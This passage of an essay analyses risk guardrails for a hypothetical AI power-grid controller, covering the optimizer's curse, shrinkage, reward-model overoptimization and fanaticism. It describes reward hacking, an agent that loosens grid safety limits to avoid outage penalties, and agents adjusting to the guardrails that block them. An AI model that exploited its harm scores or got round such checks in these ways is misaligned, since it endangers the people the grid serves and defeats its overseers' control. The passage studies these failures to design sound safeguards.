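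An estimate falls below 10⁻⁸ if it is at least two standard deviations too low. This happens 2.3% of the time, so about 23 of the 1,000 actions look acceptable. The lowest estimate is typically 3.24 standard deviations too low, at 10^(−9.24), or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. For this action, the controller calculates an expected harm of 6 units and a net gain of 94, but the true expected harm is 10,000 units.

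| Candidate actions | Chance that at least one looks acceptable | Typical lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 21% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 90% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The lowest estimate is about 1,700 times too low, even though the estimates aren't optimistic as a group. They are centred on the truth on a logarithmic scale, and their ordinary average is about 14 times too high, because an estimate ten times too high raises the average far more than one ten times too low reduces it.

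The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse means a naive estimate of what the optimizer will get is too optimistic, not that the optimizer chooses badly. That holds when the machine has to pick one of the options and its estimates are equally accurate, since the best-looking option is then still the best guess. But the controller can also do nothing. If it decides whether to act by comparing the best-looking option's estimate with a fixed threshold, an overly optimistic estimate can lead it to act when it shouldn't.

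### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior for the true values. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of an estimated probability. If the logarithms of the true probabilities follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, then the best guess for the true logarithm is

m + w × (x − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

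This pulls every estimate towards m, and pulls harder when the errors are large compared with the real differences. To calculate expected harm, the controller also needs the average probability rather than the middle one, and that is

10^(m + w(x − m) + 1.15wσ²)

In the example, all 1,000 actions are equally dangerous, so τ and w are both 0. Every corrected estimate is 10⁻⁶, and the controller rejects every action. If the designer thought the true probabilities varied by one order of magnitude, w would be one half. The lowest estimate would rise from 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to an average of 9 × 10⁻⁸, and the controller would still reject the action.

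The correction removes the disappointment because the corrected figure already accounts for all the estimates, and the machine's choice depends only on those estimates. If the prior is right, the true figure should match the corrected one on average, whichever action the machine picks.

Shrinking can also change which action looks best. Suppose one action has an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ with a typical error of 0.2 orders of magnitude, and a second has an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ with a typical error of 1.5 orders. With m at −6 and τ at 1, the corrected averages are about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, so the second action, which had looked ten times safer, now looks more than 20 times as dangerous as the first.

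The formula needs values for m, τ and σ, which companies that run many experiments can get from their records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method at Meta, where the effects of the changes that look best in trials tend to be overestimated. It estimates the prior from data and adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues report less bias than with existing methods, both in simulations and in real use at the company, even when some of their assumptions were badly wrong. In an earlier paper on the method, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection.

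The controller's owner has no comparable record. The owner can calculate that the 1,000 estimates have an average close to −6 and a standard deviation close to 1 on the logarithmic scale. But that spread combines real differences with errors, and the owner can't tell from the estimates alone how much of it is error. The table gives the corrected probability for the lowest estimate under different assumptions.

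| Assumed typical error, in orders of magnitude | Weight w on the estimate | Corrected probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the truth) | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Reject |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | Reject |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | Reject |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ | Accept |

An owner who thinks the estimates are twice as accurate as they are will accept an action that is 100 times too dangerous, even after correcting for the curse. To measure the typical error, the owner would need to know the true probability of catastrophe for some actions, and finding those probabilities takes hundreds of millions of trials.

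Two other problems are worse. If all the estimates come from one model and are a hundred times too low, their average will be 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁶, and shrinking will pull every estimate towards the wrong value. The correction also assumes that the tail follows a bell curve. If that curve leaves out hidden faults that don't affect the estimates, the corrected figure can be far too low, which is the same problem Ord and colleagues warned about with unsound models.

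### Training against a learned score

So far the machine has only chosen among existing candidates, and it encountered errors in its estimates by chance. Training changes which candidates the machine produces. Suppose one possible action in a billion has an estimated probability of harm that is a million times too low. A machine that compares 1,000 random candidates would encounter such an action about once in a million decisions. If training rewards low harm scores and the action comes up once during training, the machine may learn to propose it regularly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a learned score can be accurate on average and still fail, because optimisation concentrates on the regions where its errors are large and favourable. False records of harm, like those from the disabled sensor, create such regions before training starts.

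Most measurements of this effect concern *reward models*, neural networks trained to predict which of two replies people will prefer. Developers then train a language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A harm score works the same way, except that the machine seeks low scores instead of high ones.

To measure true quality cheaply, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on preference labels from the large one. They then optimised against the proxies, either by training a language model or by generating n replies and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise.

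They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the distribution of replies has moved from the original (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence). For the best of n replies, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the true score followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α / 2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both delayed the fall.

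The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the true score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, the expected true score for a given proxy score would follow the same shrinkage formula as before, so it would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in that data, so the proxy continues to reward length even when extra length no longer helps. Shrinking every score by the same factor would leave the order of the replies unchanged, so it couldn't prevent the fall.

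Recent work has asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, generated up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the best true score that each proxy could achieve. This peak grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified model with bell-shaped rewards, that the gain can't exceed

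σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ here is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is no obstacle, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 38%.

The evidence for slow growth is strong, since straight-line and square-root growth both fitted much worse. The exact formula is less certain, because growth with ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better in two of the tests with noisy preferences. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with ln(pM), so that optimisation stops when the data run out.

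These results suggest that true harm would fall at first and then rise while the harm score continued to improve. The researchers could see the turning point because a larger model graded every reply. The controller has no such grader, so if training raised its true probability of catastrophe from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, the first sign would be a catastrophe, about ten days later on average.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a capable enough machine that optimises a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. One example is a software agent that runs an energy grid and earns reward for preventing outages. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. An agent that acted at random would probably do little damage, because causing serious harm takes competence.

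Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that a safe measure must contain:

information ≥ D / a

where a is the best average chance that a capable machine has of bringing about any one particular outcome, and D depends on how far acceptable performance is above what a machine with an arbitrary goal would achieve. On a scale where 1 is the best possible, suppose that acceptable performance is 0.5, an arbitrary goal achieves 0.01, and a is one in a billion. D is then 2.3 bits, and the measure needs 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues expect an impossible one because they suppose that specifying a single acceptable outcome could take terabytes. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. So the proof shows how a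 catastrophe could follow from competence, but whether it would depends on assumptions that nobody has measured.

### Fewer candidates, second opinions and separate checks

The obvious defence is to optimise less. Marklund and colleagues prove that optimising even a measure with very little information by the right amount can do better than not optimising, but the proof doesn't specify that amount. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that penalising a model for moving away from the original had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. Both the penalty and early stopping give up some of the benefit that more optimisation might have brought.

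Fewer candidates would help the controller less than the earlier table suggests, because it makes a million decisions a day. With 1,000 candidates for each decision, it would nearly always find one that looked acceptable, and would cause about one catastrophe a day. With one candidate for each decision, it would accept 2.3% of the candidates, or about 23,000 actions a day, and cause a catastrophe every 44 days. In that time it would earn about 100 million units and lose ten billion. Even with only one candidate, the threshold selects actions whose risk is underestimated. A risk budget shared among the steps has the same weakness if the controller deducts the estimated probability for each action.

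A more effective safeguard is for the controller to pick an action with one estimator and check it with another whose errors are unrelated. The second estimate hasn't been selected for being low, so the dangerous action passes only 2.3% of the time. But the check has to be final, because if the controller can keep trying all 23 acceptable-looking actions, the chance that one gets through rises to about 41%.

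Averaging four independent estimates (on the logarithmic scale) halves the typical error, leaving only about a 3% chance that any of the 1,000 actions looks acceptable. But if the four estimators share most of their errors (a correlation of 0.8), about 15 actions still look acceptable, compared with 23 for one estimator. Models trained on similar data probably share many errors. Jacob Eisenstein and others, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, report in the title of their paper that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

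Developers can also update the score during training, as new kinds of mistake appear. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Such retraining depends on people noticing the mistakes, and a rambling answer is much easier to notice than a change in a tiny probability.

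The remaining defence is to keep the harm estimate out of training and use it only to check the finished machine's actions. The machine then has no direct incentive to find the estimator's errors, which leaves only the statistical curse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues for keeping some evidence of quality independent of the score being optimised. In one example, the share of a system's explanations that passed an AI judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after an automatic revision to its written instructions. The system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision in identifying defects hadn't changed.

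That separation is hard to maintain. If a developer trains 20 versions of a machine and releases the one with the best harm score, the developer has used the score to select the machine, even though no training step used it. An agent can also adjust to the guardrail if it sees which of its actions are blocked, as Ray's two agents showed. The data behind the estimate may need protecting too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model.

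A machine that never learns from a harm score may propose more harmful actions, so the guardrail has more to catch. The harm that gets through is the share of harmful proposals multiplied by the miss rate. If training against the score made harmful proposals ten times rarer but raised the miss rate from 1% to 10%, the two effects would cancel out. A sensible compromise is to train against one estimator and keep a second, built from different data, for a final check. A developer can test whether this works for ordinary harms by measuring both factors. Both are too small to measure for a catastrophe with a probability near 10⁻⁸, so the case for a separate check rests on the argument that a machine can't learn to exploit errors it never encounters in training.

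## Should a tiny probability of enormous harm ever be ignored?

The power-grid controller's catastrophe has a fixed severity of 10¹⁰ units, so some probabilities of it are too small to matter. At 10⁻¹⁵ per action, the expected harm is a hundred-thousandth of a unit, against a benefit of 100 units. If severity has no upper limit, however, no probability is small enough to dismiss, because a large enough harm would still outweigh the benefit. *Fanaticism* is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good or bad outcome can outweigh any certain, moderate one. A machine that minimises expected harm with no limit on severity is fanatical in this sense.

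### Pascal's mugging and the St Petersburg game

The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly cost. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, has a mugger try a finite version of this argument on him. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he claims to have magic powers and offers extra days of happy life in exchange for Pascal's wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 10¹⁸ of them. The expected gain is

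10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

and Pascal, who maximises expected value and sets no limit on it, hands over the wallet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, where the possible victim is an AI and the mugger threatens harm. He demands five dollars and says he will otherwise use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. Yet it takes only a few symbols to write, so a prior that favours simple theories can't make the threat improbable enough to offset the harm. If the mugger's story took 1,000 bits to describe, its prior would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, and multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths by that would still leave an enormous expected harm. A machine that follows this calculation would therefore pay the mugger,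 even though a person would laugh at him.

One answer is that bigger promises are less credible. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) makes a similar reply to Bostrom, whose Pascal reasons this way about money before the mugger mentions magic. If the chance of receiving N days fell as 1/N², the expected value would fall as 1/N, so larger promises would be worth less. But this requires a prior that gives lower probability to larger outcomes, as well as to outcomes with longer descriptions. Yudkowsky considers a similar penalty for theories that require enormous computations, but worries that it would also count against the existence of other galaxies.

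Perhaps the tiny chances cancel out, since paying the mugger might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) discusses the same reply for infinite values and thinks it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the symmetry were exact in every case. With stakes this large, even the slightest difference between the two chances would settle whether to pay. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected values. This resembles Smith and Winkler's recommendation to shrink estimates, and it also depends on the prior, because the problem can return if the prior allows for unlimited harm.

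The *St Petersburg game* produces a similar result without a mugger. It pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, so its expected value is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. If the payments were losses, a machine minimising expected harm would accept any certain loss, however large, to avoid a game that costs only 2 units half the time. With a limit of 30 terms, the expected loss is only 30, even though the largest loss is about a billion. As with heavy-tailed losses, the answer depends on where the tail stops.

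### A chain of small trades

Rejecting expected value isn't enough to avoid the problem. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, so the person accepts, and the devil keeps offering new tickets, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a probability below 10⁻²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

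Beckstead and Thomas note that the argument also works for harms. With made-up numbers, it goes like this:

1. Start with a certain loss of 100 units.
2. Compare it with a 99.9% chance of losing 1,000. The second option seems worse.
3. Keep multiplying the loss by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each option seems worse than the one before.
4. After 50,000 steps, the probability of any loss is below 10⁻²¹.
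5. If "worse than" is *transitive*, so that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then the last option is worse than the first.

A machine that accepts all five steps should therefore take a sure loss of 100 units to avoid a less than 10⁻²¹ chance of a much larger loss. The argument works for any starting loss and any final probability, so its conclusion is fanaticism (which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness).

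The only ways to avoid that conclusion are to reject a comparison in the chain or to give up transitivity. Rejecting a comparison, which is called *timidity*, means that at some point a slight fall in probability makes up for any increase in the loss, even a trillionfold one. Giving up transitivity is hardly better, because a machine could then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and have no best choice among the three.

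Fanaticism has another problem. Beckstead and Thomas start with any prize and choose a second prize so large that a half chance of it is better than getting the first for certain. They choose a third so large that a quarter chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. They then combine these chances into one gamble, with a half chance of the second prize, a quarter chance of the third, and so on. This gamble is better than every prize it could yield. Whatever prize a fanatic won, they would trade it for another play, even though the new play is no better than the first. The construction does not assume that gambles are ranked by expected value.

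### The case for accepting fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that fanaticism is less absurd than the alternatives. Wilkinson's example is a donor who can save one life for certain or fund research with perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. He admits that choosing the research feels wrong, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

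His first argument is the chain of trades. His second concerns scale. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and says that a tiny chance ε of any gain, however large, is never better than a certain gain v. There are two possibilities for gains smaller than v:

- For a small enough certain gain, the long shot is better. Multiplying all the values by the same number can then reverse the ranking, although the choice has the same structure and the unit of value is arbitrary.
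- The long shot is never better, however small the certain gain. Then somewhere between ε and 1 there are two probabilities, as close together as anyone likes, such that an astronomical gain at the lower one is no better than a trivial gain at the higher one.

His other two arguments add uncertainty about events that the choice can't affect, such as how much good there was in ancient Egypt. Suppose a donor can either add one unit of good for certain or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding an enormous amount. The donor cares about the total good in all of history, and the uncertainty about Egypt follows a very wide, heavy-tailed curve centred on zero. If the curve's width is about 1,000 units, the certain unit raises the chance that the total is above zero by 0.03 percentage points. The gamble raises it by 0.05 points, because the total would otherwise be below zero half the time, and the gamble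 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lifting it above zero.

With a suitable curve and a large enough prize, the gamble gives at least as good a chance as the certain unit of reaching every possible total. It is then better by *stochastic dominance*, a principle that even most opponents of expected value accept. Someone who rejects fanaticism may therefore have to choose the certain unit if they know what happened in Egypt, and the gamble if they don't. Wilkinson also imagines uncertainty about the ancient Indus Valley that years of research could remove. The donor knows that the gamble would no longer look better whatever the research found, but still has to prefer it until the research is done.

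These arguments are strong if total value has no limit and a machine should take all of it into account. An owner who only wants to limit the losses of one power grid can reject that assumption, but it is harder to reject for a designer whose machine is supposed to count all harm to people. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney proposes a middle position in which preferences are incomplete and neither the long shot nor the certain gain has to be better. The machine then needs some other rule to choose, as it does with a range of probabilities.

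### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith defended the idea in 2014, arguing that decision-makers have limited time and can't calculate probabilities exactly, so any rule for them must allow a margin of error. He concluded that, since everyone may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero, they may also ignore one whose probability is within that margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin too, which would permit ignoring probabilities twice as large, then three times as large, and eventually all of them. Smith's preferred version also lets the cut-off vary. In a choice with finitely many outcomes, it can be lower than the smallest probability, so this version doesn't rule out fanaticism.

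Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that maximising expected value works well in the long run, but that people live only once and too briefly for extremely unlikely outcomes to average out. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force when people choose for themselves, but less for moral choices, because many people make them and the results average out across all those choices. The argument is even weaker for a controller that takes a million actions a day.

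Suppose the controller ignores any catastrophe with a probability below 10⁻⁷. It will accept an action at 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is five times the break-even probability. Over a year of such actions, the expected number of catastrophes is

365,000,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 18

The controller earns 3.65 × 10¹⁰ units and loses about five times as much. The cut-off gives a different verdict if it applies to a longer stretch of the controller's work:

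| What the cut-off applies to | Probability of at least one catastrophe | Ignored? |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| One minute (694 actions) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | No |
| One day | 4.9% | No |
| One year | More than 99.999% | No |

A cut-off for whole policies avoids the 18 catastrophes, but it would hardly ever apply to this controller, because three actions are enough to exceed it. It is also unclear how many actions to group together. If a year is a better unit than an action, the controller's whole lifetime, or the lifetimes of a thousand controllers, may be better still. Michael Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that, for a large series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value every time. That seems right for the controller, which takes a long series of actions with equal stakes.

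The verdict can also depend on how finely the designer divides the outcomes. Suppose an action has a 10⁻⁶ chance of causing a blackout, ten times the cut-off. If the designer lists 20 equally likely kinds of blackout according to which region fails first, each has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the controller ignores them all. Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix called *tail discounting*, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. The controller then ignores at most 10⁻⁷ of the blackout's 10⁻⁶ probability, however many kinds the designer lists.

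Tail discounting still gives almost no weight to a catastrophe just below the cut-off but heavy weight to one just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the cut-off leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to cyclic preferences, and that letting the cut-off vary with context doesn't help.

A cut-off also ignores useful differences between risks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who exclude improbable possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. They also stop caring how bad an excluded outcome is. Suppose the controller can switch a load in two ways, one worth 100 units with a catastrophe probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the other worth 99 units with a probability of 10⁻¹². If it ignores both probabilities, it picks the first for one extra unit, although the first has an expected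 harm of 500 units and the second only 0.01.

*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that people who ignore small probabilities can lose money for nothing. Their choices violate *Independence*, the condition that a preference between two options shouldn't change when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. For example, suppose there is a 5% chance of a fault in the next hour. If it occurs, the controller could take an emergency action that is worth 100 units but has a 10⁻⁶ chance of causing a catastrophe.

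- Before the hour starts, a plan to take the action has a catastrophe probability of 5% × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻⁸. The controller ignores it and would pay 1 unit to adopt the plan, which has an expected benefit of 5.
- If the fault occurs, the probability is 10⁻⁶, which is above the cut-off. The action now has an expected harm of 10,000 units, and the controller would pay another unit to cancel the plan.

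The controller has paid and never takes the action, whether or not the fault occurs. It could avoid this by sticking to its plan, but then it would have to take an action it rates as 100 times too dangerous. Kosonen discusses several ways to avoid exploitation and concludes that this problem still undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities.

A cut-off is easier to defend as a rounding rule, which saves the machine from calculating things that can't affect its choice. The designer can calculate the cut-off from the severity of the catastrophe and the number of actions. For example, under the earlier risk budget of 1% over ten years, each action's equal share is 2.7 × 10⁻¹², and the controller could ignore probabilities up to that level. An action at that level has an expected harm of only 0.027 units. But this rule doesn't protect against the mugger, because it works only if the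 designer already knows the largest possible harm.

### Putting a limit on harm

*Bounded utility* gives outcomes a maximum value or a maximum badness. A designer could count a loss L as

counted harm = L × K / (L + K)

where K is the limit. With K at 10¹⁰, small losses count almost in full. The controller's catastrophe counts as 5 × 10⁹, and a loss of 10¹² counts as 9.9 × 10⁹. Since nothing can count for more than 10¹⁰, a probability below 10⁻⁸ can never outweigh a benefit of 100 units, whatever a mugger threatens. The cut-off comes from the limit and the benefit, so it doesn't create a sudden jump.

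Limiting how much a loss can count makes the machine reckless about very large losses. Suppose it must choose between a certain loss of 10¹¹ and a coin toss between no loss and a loss of 10³⁰. The certain loss counts as 9.1 × 10⁹ and the coin toss as at most 5 × 10⁹, so the machine chooses the coin toss. Raising K only moves the problem to larger losses. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful of limits on badness, because further years of suffering don't seem to get less bad as they add up.

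The counted harm of a new disaster also depends on past harm if the machine adds up all the harm there has ever been. If earlier disasters caused 10¹² units of harm, another catastrophe of 10¹⁰ units raises the counted total by only about a million. If benefits still count in full, the break-even probability rises from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to about 1 in 10,000. A designer could avoid this by counting only the harm from the current action, but then the counted harm from a series of separate disasters would have no limit, even though the counted harm from a single disaster of the same total size would.

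Bounded theories can still favour actions that are unlikely to work. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was good. If the past was good, the world's value is already close to the maximum, so a modest benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing. A bounded theory may therefore favour helping a few people in a way that works only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true, because there would then be more room for improvement.

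A designer who is unsure whether harm has a limit can't simply average the two views. Suppose the machine weights a bounded theory at 999,999 in a million and an unbounded one at one in a million. The weighted sum still has no limit, so a mugger only needs to threaten a harm a million times larger. Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this for anyone who treats uncertainty about values the same way as uncertainty about facts. They suggest this may be a reason to reject that approach.

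### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Lara Buchak's theory of 2013, *risk-weighted expected utility*, keeps the values of outcomes as they are but adjusts the probabilities with a *risk function* r. The value of an option is

Σ [r(chance of x or better) − r(chance of better than x)] × u(x)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x, and u(x) is the utility of each. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², a cautious choice, the formula gives the average of the worse result in two independent tries.

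For the controller, the probability of a catastrophe in at least one of two tries is about 2p, so the rule treats a catastrophe as twice as likely as it is. The break-even probability therefore falls from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁹. Like CVaR, the rule gives extra weight to the worst cases, but less of it.

The rule therefore doesn't help someone who wants to ignore tiny chances of disaster, because it gives them more weight. It does give less weight to tiny chances of a prize, so Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ becomes 10⁻³², but the mugger can make up for that by offering 10³⁴ days. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, the theory avoids fanaticism only if utility has a limit. A designer could choose an r that gives a 99.99999% chance of safety the same weight as certainty, but that would be a form of tail discounting, with the same problems.

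The result also depends on whether this rule is applied to single actions or to policies. Suppose each action has a 7 × 10⁻⁹ chance of causing a catastrophe. The controller rejects a single action because its weighted harm is 140 units and its benefit is only 100. Over ten years of such actions, the expected number of catastrophes is about 25.6, but the rule uses the average for the worse of two tries, which is about 28.4. The weighted harm is then 2.84 × 10¹¹ units and the benefit is 3.65 × 10¹¹, so the same rule approves the whole policy. Kosonen notes that much of her discussion applies to other theories that violate Independence, and risk-weighted utility is one of them.

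### Doing nothing is also risky

A machine that counts every tiny probability of harm may be unable to act. Any switch the controller makes has some chance of leading to a disaster of any given size. If the guardrail puts no limit on severity and gives inaction a score of zero, it will block every action.

But doing nothing also carries a tiny probability of disaster. Suppose a harm of 10⁴⁰ units has a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁰ if the controller switches a load and 2 × 10⁻³⁰ if it doesn't. The difference in expected harm is 10¹⁰ units, which makes the benefit of 100 irrelevant. No evidence could show which probability is higher, so the controller's choice to do nothing is based on noise rather than caution. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar problem for infinite outcomes, where it often seems impossible to work out how an action changes the only probability that matters.

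The problem is more manageable with ordinary stakes, but the designer still has to specify a baseline to compare the machine's actions with. Suppose a switch has a catastrophe probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and is worth 100 units more than any of the baselines below. The guardrail allows the switch if it adds less than 100 units of expected harm relative to the baseline.

| Baseline | Probability of catastrophe under the baseline | Added expected harm from switching | Verdict |
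|---|---|---|---|
| A grid with no risk | 0 | 500 | Block |
| Skip this switch | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50 | Allow |
| Human operators take over | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | −1,500 | Allow |

A guardrail that looks only at the probability of harm from the proposed action uses the first baseline, which isn't an option anyone has. A baseline matters once there is a threshold or limit on harm. If the controller instead picked the available option with the best balance of benefit and expected harm, subtracting the same baseline from every option wouldn't change their order.

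A baseline can also be too lenient. A switch with a catastrophe probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ looks like an improvement when compared with human operators, even though skipping it would carry only about a quarter of the risk. The baseline should therefore be the safest available option, and the designer needs to estimate its risk as carefully as the risk of acting. That can be difficult because records of a grid with the controller running contain little information about what would have happened without it.

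The controller's own actions can change the baseline too. Suppose a series of switches, each acceptable compared with skipping it, leaves the grid so fragile that skipping the next one has a 10⁻⁵ chance of causing a blackout. Almost any switch would then pass the comparison. If the designer fixes the baseline at the grid's original condition, the guardrail will detect the increase in risk, but it may also block the switches needed to make the grid safe again. The designer needs to keep both baselines, the current one for choosing the controller's next action and the original one for judging whether the controller should have been running at all.
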